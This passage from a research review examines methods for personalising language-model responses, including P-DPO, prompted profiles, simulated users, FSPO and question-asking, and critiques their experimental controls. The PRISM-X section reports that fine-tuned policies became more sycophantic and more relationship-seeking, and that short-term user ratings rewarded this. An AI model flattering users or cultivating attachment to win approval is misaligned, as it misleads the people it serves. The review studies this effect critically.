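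The result is a good reason for a developer who wants titles like these to try examples first. It is weaker evidence that the policy learned the researcher's taste, because examples also show the field's title style and technical terms, and similar papers by the same person may share many words. Examples from another researcher in the same field would have helped to separate these effects. The comparison was also uneven, because the policy that took the examples as input had 7 billion parameters, while the reward models had only half a billion.

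Titles are also a poor measure of personal taste in other ways. Co-authors, journals and disciplinary conventions influence them, and a title the researcher would have liked just as much can score badly if it uses different words. The preference pairs mostly test whether a title fits the abstract, which requires no knowledge of the researcher. This probably explains why the pooled model did so well on them.

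### Choosing among finished responses

Whether best-of-N sampling is too slow for personalisation depends on the length of the text. Rezk and colleagues dismissed it as too slow and tested only guided decoding. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor to generate 64 short candidates in about 0.65 seconds and 64 long answers in about 11 seconds.

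Their experiments also suggest that choosing among finished responses works better than steering. They trained a small network to predict how closely a candidate would match a reference text, usually the user's own. On paper titles, using this network to choose the best of 64 candidates scored 39.6 on ROUGE-L, and using it to steer decoding scored 38.2. (ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.) On seven of their nine datasets, steering scored between a single sampled response and the best of four candidates. On the other two, it did worse than a single response for news headlines and better than the best of 64 for rewritten tweets.

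General reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were poor at choosing among candidates. For paper titles, the best of them achieved only 2% of the improvement that would come from always picking the candidate closest to the researcher's title. The small trained network did much better, though no reward model could achieve the full improvement because some candidates match the researcher's wording by luck.

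On three datasets of product and business recommendations, Ma, Zhang and Zhao tested their own network and several personalised methods, including LoRe, PReF and VPL, by replacing each user's information with another user's. The swap changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.08 points on a 100-point scale, so any gains from the personalised rewards had little to do with individual users. The policy already had each user's profile when it wrote the candidates, which may have left little for a personalised reward to add.

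### Why Personalized RewardBench seems to disagree

Ma and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Rezk and colleagues, arguing that accuracy on Personalized RewardBench predicts how well a reward model will improve a policy. But their correlations are hardly stronger than those of Rezk and colleagues. Kendall's tau, calculated from their results for six reward models, is 0.20 for best-of-N and 0.33 for training with PPO. Rezk and colleagues' figures for policy accuracy were 0.08 to 0.31 on summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM.

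The results differ more for the text itself. On Pref-LaMP, tau between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 was between −0.11 and −0.15. Several differences in design could explain this:

- **Applying the reward.** Best-of-N and PPO score finished responses, which is what reward models learn to do. Guided decoding relies on scores for unfinished ones.
- **Judging the text.** Ma and colleagues' judge shared its criteria with the benchmark, which favours agreement between the two. ROUGE-1 measures shared words, which the Pref-LaMP reward models never learned to predict.
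- **Choosing the reward models.** Ma and colleagues compared general reward models of different sizes and from different developers. Rezk and colleagues compared mostly personalised methods built on the same small model.
- **Spread of results.** PPO changed the policy a great deal, for better or worse. Most of the guided titles on Pref-LaMP scored within a point of one another, so even a real benefit from accuracy would have been hard to detect.

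The narrow spread on Pref-LaMP is probably the main reason for the difference. Chance could also account for much of it, since one study included only six reward models and the other about nine.

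## Policies given a user's answers compared with policies without them

Developers can give the policy itself information about the user instead of scoring responses with a separate reward model. This information can be the user's earlier ratings, their written description of what they want, or their replies to the model's questions. People seem comfortable giving such information. In a survey by Kirk and colleagues, PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that use explicit judgements or statements at 74.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history and similar data.

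### Different responses and better-fitting ones

Giving a policy a user's answers almost always changes what it writes, since even an irrelevant paragraph in the prompt will change some of the words. It is harder to show that the change suits that user. Suppose Cleo describes what she wants, then prefers the new responses to the old ones 65% of the time. If she also prefers responses written from Ben's description to the old ones 63% of the time, nearly all of the gain doesn't depend on her own description.

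A good experiment therefore includes both a policy given another user's answers and a policy given none. The user should also judge the responses, because anyone else has to guess what the user would like. Few experiments meet all these conditions.

Even the other-user control can mislead. If Cleo usually writes about gardening and the substitute history is all about tax, the responses may get worse because notes on tax don't help with gardening. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) addresses this by keeping the question and the trained model fixed while replacing the user's history with increasingly similar ones: a random user's, then a similar user's, then a synthetic one assembled from several other people's records. The researchers also train a separate model that never receives a history, which shows whether a stranger's history is harmful or merely useless.

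*Less Is Personal* (2026) compares a user's profile with five controls. In one, the researchers replaced one of the user's records with another person's record of similar content. They also had people judge the resulting texts without knowing which was which. The records are imperfectly matched, and the researchers warn that the comparisons "do not identify a causal effect of user identity".

The same design can test for unwanted effects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, by running the same 3,298 test prompts with no user profile, a matching profile and a mismatched one. Comparing the three conditions can separate the effect of having any profile from the effect of having the right one, but it doesn't measure whether the user prefers the result.

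### Training a policy on one person's choices

PRISM-X tested a policy that learned from each participant's own ratings, using a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO starts from the formula for the ideal policy given earlier,

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) ln(π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Any policy therefore has an implicit reward, which is high for responses that the policy is more likely to write than the starting model was. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, where c(x) cancels out:

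L = −ln σ( (1/β) [ ln(π(chosen) / π_base(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_base(rejected)) ] ).

Suppose training has made the policy twice as likely as the starting model to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one. Kirk and colleagues set 1/β, which papers on DPO usually call β, to 0.5. The implicit reward difference is then 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5), or 0.69, which implies a 67% probability that the person prefers the chosen response.

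The personalised version, P-DPO, comes from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. It gives the policy a learned vector for each user and minimises

α L(user's vector) + (1 − α) L(generic vector).

Here L(user's vector) is the DPO loss with π(y | x, u) in place of π(y | x), where u is the user who made the choice. All users share the generic vector, and the policy can use it for people who have supplied no data. Kirk and colleagues set α to 0.5, giving the two parts equal weight.

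Each user's vector is a weighted sum of ten shared components,

e_u = w_u1 V_1 + … + w_u10 V_10,

and training learns both the components and the weights. The result takes the place of ten tokens in front of the prompt, as if the user had begun with ten words from a private language. As in the reward-feature model, only a few numbers belong to each user and the rest is shared. But the network can use the vector in any way, so a taste doesn't have to take the form of a weighted sum of rewards.

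### What PRISM-X participants preferred

Kirk and colleagues trained two policies on PRISM's choices, one with P-DPO and one with ordinary DPO, which pools everyone's choices. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Participants compared them with that original model and with a prompted policy, which received a text description of the participant. All four had instructions to answer in about 50 words.

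Each of the 530 returning participants was asked to hold conversations on four subjects: anything they liked, something connected with their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had covered the first three but not the last. For each subject, the participant wrote one opening prompt, saw a response from every policy without knowing which was which, and picked the one they liked most. They then talked with all four policies for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them and bidding for a hypothetical weekly subscription.

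| Policy | Favourite opening response | Estimated chance of ranking first | Rating compared with original | Weekly bid compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personally tuned | 31.8% | 31% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 30% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | 22% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 17% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The users themselves judged the policies, two of which, the original and the pooled one, had no information about the user. Both policies fine-tuned on PRISM beat the original on every measure in the table, and their advantage was about as large for emotional wellbeing as for the subjects in the training data.

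The difference between the first two rows shows how much personalisation may have added. In the 1,984 error-free trials, participants picked the personally tuned policy's opening response about 65 more times than the pooled policy's. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). Participants' rankings after the full conversations showed no clear difference between the two policies. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a participant would rank the personally tuned policy above the pooled one 51% of the time (95% interval: 49% to 53%).

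Ratings of policies given a user's answers and policies without them differed by 1.46 points on a 100-point scale. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.8 points, which is entirely below the 4.33-point difference that came from training on everyone's choices.

Participants also picked the opening response that felt most personalised to them. The pooled policy, which had no information about them, did far better than the prompted policy, which had some, and there was no detectable difference between the pooled policy and the personally tuned one. In 79.4% of trials, the response that felt most personalised was also the participant's favourite. People may call a response personalised largely because they like it, so this question is a poor test of whether a policy has learned their tastes.

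### Errors, length and flattery

Some of the 1.46-point gap may come from technical failures. About 6.7% of conversations included an error message in place of a response, and the pooled policy had the most errors. An error on the first turn lowered a rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for errors statistically to get the 1.46. The gap was 0.9 points when they instead left out every conversation with an error, 0.7 when they left out every trial in which any policy failed, and 0.4 when they left out every participant who had seen an error. The standard error is roughly 0.7, so none of these smaller gaps is distinguishable from zero. By contrast, the gap in opening choices stayed about the same size when they left out the affected trials or participants.

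Length explains much of the difference between the fine-tuned policies and the others. Opening responses averaged 355 characters for the fine-tuned policies, 306 for the original and 262 for the prompted policy. Each extra 100 characters went with 1.57 times the odds that the participant would pick a response. If length caused all of that association, it would produce most of the observed differences:

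| Policy | Length compared with original | Odds of being picked, predicted from length alone | Observed odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personally tuned | +49 characters | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| Pooled | +49 characters | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Prompted | −44 characters | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The odds are relative to those of the original policy. Kirk and colleagues' regressions show the same pattern. After adjusting for length, the prompted policy no longer had a significant disadvantage in choices and rankings, and the pooled policy's advantage was considerably smaller. The personally tuned policy kept a significant advantage over the original. They take this as a sign that personalisation "confers benefits beyond simply producing longer text".

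That conclusion is too strong. The fine-tuned policies wrote opening responses of about the same length, so the adjustment reduces both policies' advantages by a similar amount. The personally tuned policy keeps more of its advantage because that advantage was slightly larger to begin with. It is still unclear whether personalisation caused that initial difference.

The fine-tuned policies also differed in manner. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score responses from 1 to 10 on four traits, then estimated how each trait related to ratings, holding length and the other traits constant.

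| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per extra point of the trait | Approximate effect on rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, concrete content | +0.46 | 4.88 | +2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | +1.1 |
| Seeking a relationship with the user | +0.63 | 1.11 | +0.7 |
| Taking clear positions | −0.11 | None detectable | About 0 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. By this rough calculation, the traits account for about 4 points of the 7-point gap between the average fine-tuned policy and the average of the other two. More than half of that comes from specificity, which most people would consider a real improvement. But sycophancy and relationship-seeking also contributed, and a person who rewards them during a two-minute conversation may not want them from an assistant they use every day. Participants in general rewarded these changes, and training on pooled choices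 was enough to produce them.

### Why the gain can't be pinned on personal fit

Even if the small advantage over the pooled policy is real, it may not come from the users' vectors. The two policies are separate networks trained with different losses, and one of them has ten extra tokens of input. Training runs also differ by chance, as Eldagla and colleagues found with reward models.

No participant talked with a policy that used another participant's vector. Adding this condition would require no further training, because the same network could run with the participant's own vector, the generic vector or another participant's.

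Personalisation may still be useful despite the small gain. A typical PRISM participant had supplied only six conversations, two years earlier, and the 50-word limit left little room for differences in style. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled policy may already adapt to people through what they ask, which would leave less for the user's vector to add. For example, if people who ask about religion tend to want a different tone from people who ask about football, a policy can learn this from pooled data without knowing who is asking.

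### Describing the user in the prompt

The prompted policy's poor results are weak evidence against written descriptions, because they combine four versions of the policy. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and they also varied the prompt. Some prompts contained only demographic details, such as age, gender and employment. Others added the participant's written wishes and a profile that GPT-4o had compiled from their past conversations and choices.

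A footnote gives average ratings of 52 for the demographic prompts and 59 for the fuller ones, but the groups may be labelled wrongly. In the paper's regression, the two kinds of prompt differ by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error, while the larger model is rated 6.0 points lower than the smaller one. The regression estimates are about 58 for the smaller model and 52 for the larger, close to the footnote's averages. The gap in the footnote may therefore reflect model size, in which case it isn't evidence that a person's past choices are more useful than their age and job.

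The original policy also had 8 billion parameters, and its average rating works out to about 59. Adding a description of the user to the same model therefore lowered the rating by roughly one point, and most of the prompted policy's 3.61-point deficit came from the larger model. It isn't clear why the larger model did worse, but it may have kept more strictly to the 50-word limit, which would have lowered participants' ratings.

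The experiment shows that these prompts didn't help these models. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't optimise the prompts and that stronger models would probably make better use of them. A GPT-4o profile could also have misled the policy. The one they print describes a retired man, whose own statement was about teamwork, as favouring "informative and concise" responses, whereas most participants rewarded longer ones.

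In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek advice from a language model once a day for five days. One version of the model used an intake survey, another used memory of earlier conversations, and a third had no personalisation. The way people interacted with the models changed in several respects over the five days, but mainly because of repeated use. Without the unpersonalised group, personalisation could easily have seemed to be the cause. The study was about how people perceive and behave towards AI, so it didn't directly test whether personalisation made the advice fit each person better.

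### Simulated participants

Many personalisation methods have been tested only on simulated users, so Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, values and written wishes. It ranked the four policies after reading the person's real conversations in one version, and after having its own conversations in the other.

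Both versions recovered the overall popularity of the policies, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. But the version that used real conversations swapped the top two policies, so relying on it would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether personal tuning beats pooled training.

Matching individuals was much harder. Kendall's tau between the simulated and real rankings averaged 0.22 for the simulation that read the person's conversations and 0.11 for the one that held its own conversations. Kirk and colleagues compare these with the 0.57 between participants' own ratings and rankings. A more revealing benchmark is a predictor that ignores the participant and always ranks the policies by overall popularity. By Kirk and colleagues' estimates of how often each policy beats each other one, it would order about 59% of pairs correctly, for a tau of roughly 0.18. The simulation that read the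 real conversations did only slightly better than this, and the one that held its own did worse.

The results are similar for predicting a user's favourite policy. Always naming the personally tuned policy would be right about 31% of the time. The simulation that read the actual conversation was right 40.1% of the time. The one that had only the person's profile was right 32.3% of the time, so the profile alone helped very little.

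The simulated users also behaved differently from real participants. In the version where they held their own conversations, they ranked the first policy they saw best in 44.9% of trials and the last policy best in only 7.2%, while real participants showed only a slight preference for one position. The simulated users wrote polished messages, volunteered more about their values and agreed with the models far more readily. A policy tuned to please them would be tuned to behavior unlike that of real users. Simulations like these, which rely on simple prompting of an older model, may be good enough to show which policy is more popular, but not whether a policy suits a particular user.

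### Synthetic training users and real test users

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on simulated users and tested it on real people. The method, few-shot preference optimisation, puts several of a user's past choices in the prompt and trains the policy to favour the response that the same user chose for another question. Training covers many users, so the policy learns to infer a user's preferences from a few choices. It can then adapt to a new user without fitting weights or vectors for them.

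Their main version changes the DPO loss. If h is the expression in square brackets in the DPO formula, the new loss is

(h − β/2)².

Under DPO, widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses always lowers the loss, though by less and less. The new loss has a target for this gap and penalises the policy for overshooting it.

Singh and colleagues created 1,500 synthetic users who varied in age, gender and location, and had language models write responses that took different approaches to each question. The first descriptions of these users were too vague to determine many of their choices. A user with no stated view on food might prefer a vegan recipe in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. The team kept adding details until the description determined the answer. Before this step, the labels were about as predictable as those of a person who gives their usual answer 66% of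 the time. Afterwards, the figure was about 97%, which is probably far more consistent than real people are.

The team compared several policies with an untrained Llama model of 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the responses, using each synthetic user's description:

| Policy | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| User's choices in the prompt, no further training | 63.2% |
| Pooled preference training, no user information | 72.4% |
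| Few-shot preference optimisation | 82.6% |
| Few-shot preference optimisation, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Untrained model given the user's true description | 90.9% |

Pooled training accounted for more than two thirds of the 32.6-point improvement over an even split. Personal choices added about ten points, and writing a description of the user added nearly eight more.

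In the human test, 50 people chose between two responses to each of nine questions. The policy used each person's choices to answer 11 new questions, and participants compared its responses with unpersonalised ones. They preferred the personalised responses to the untrained model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate the diverse synthetic responses 72% of the time. The questions asked for recommendations, such as what to do at the weekend, where tastes differ in obvious ways. The team matched the policies for length, formatting and the number of different suggestions, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result.

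This is the most encouraging result with real users, but it doesn't show how much of the gain was personal. The human test left out the pooled preference-trained policy, which had beaten the untrained model 72.4% of the time with simulated users and might have come close to 68% with people. The test also left out a version that used another participant's nine choices, which would have tested personal fit directly. Either comparison would have been easy to add.

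Singh and colleagues also used their method to predict choices in PRISM, with the policy's implicit reward as the score. They report 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. This gain of 21 points is far larger than the other PRISM results, most of which are within a point or two of zero. They describe the test only briefly and don't say whether the choices in the prompt and the test pairs came from different conversations. If they didn't, the policy could have seen the same response in both places, the kind of leak described earlier.

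If a user's examples and test pairs share responses, replacing the examples with another user's choices wouldn't expose the leak. The replacement would also remove the shared responses, so accuracy would fall and the drop would look like evidence of personal taste. This control is informative only if the examples and test pairs come from separate conversations.

### Letting the policy ask questions

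A user's earlier ratings and written descriptions may not cover what matters for the current request, so a policy can ask the user questions rather than rely on them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model interviews a person and then uses the transcript to predict their decisions.

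The experiments involved 388 people and covered three topics: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each participant spent up to five minutes giving information by one method. In the GATE groups, GPT-4 asked open or yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for articles only, labelled examples from an existing collection. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each.

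Li and colleagues measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer and compared it with the probability before any interaction. Interviews improved the predictions in all three topics, although for email addresses only the invented examples improved them significantly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the written paragraphs in every topic, but the difference for stealing bread could have been due to chance. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

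In the email task, participants' written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse on average than having no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The person probably hadn't thought of universities until they saw the example. An interviewer that proposes unusual cases can reveal such omissions before they cause mistakes.

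An interview could also change the preferences it is supposed to discover, as happened to some participants in Blair and colleagues' study of respectful behaviour. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the test answers of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no systematic difference.

In GATE's tests, GPT-4 predicted yes-or-no decisions rather than writing responses for people to judge, so it acted more like a personalised reward model than a policy. The experiments also didn't test GPT-4 with another person's transcript, so they don't separate the effect of information about the participant from the effect of information about people in general. A stranger's interview about stealing bread might still help GPT-4 predict a participant's decisions, because it shows which circumstances people tend to consider and how lenient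 they are. Personal information probably did matter, since participants disagreed a good deal. The average question was about as divisive as one that splits people 77 to 23.

Later work on asking questions has often relied less on the user's own judgement. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to ask up to ten questions of a simulated user who has a hidden profile. If the profile doesn't contain an answer, the simulated user has no preference. The researchers score how closely the wording of the reconstructed profile matches the original. This measures whether the questions uncover what is in the profile, but no person judges a response based on that profile.

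Asking questions can also help without revealing any personal taste. In *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), eight people made about 500 comparisons between models on mathematics problems with a missing premise. They preferred the model trained to ask for missing information 52% of the time, and a reasoning model without that training 20% of the time. The model that asked was also right 59% of the time, compared with 31% for the other. But the missing premise is the same for every user, so this isn't evidence that a policy can adapt to individuals.

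*Is That Clear?* (2026) comes closer to personal preference. Its assistant makes recommendations in six scenarios, each with three smaller decisions. In one condition, it first asks about two of the three, each time offering a choice between two options that both have a benefit and a drawback. Neither option is correct, so the answer can only express the person's priorities. Because the assistant doesn't ask about the third decision, the researchers can compare how people react to mistakes on the decisions it asked about and on the one it didn't. Asking a question creates an expectation, so someone who has just said they prefer a cheaper hotel may be more annoyed by an expensive one than someone who wasn't asked.

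Asking also has a drawback, even when the assistant makes good use of the reply. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 people in the United States judged 230 messages to an assistant, each paired with a direct answer and two kinds of follow-up question. They most often preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, though they were more open to questions when the message asked for advice about a dilemma or help with creative work. Participants never saw the improved answer that might have followed a question, so the study measures how much people dislike being asked, but not whether the eventual response would have been worth it.
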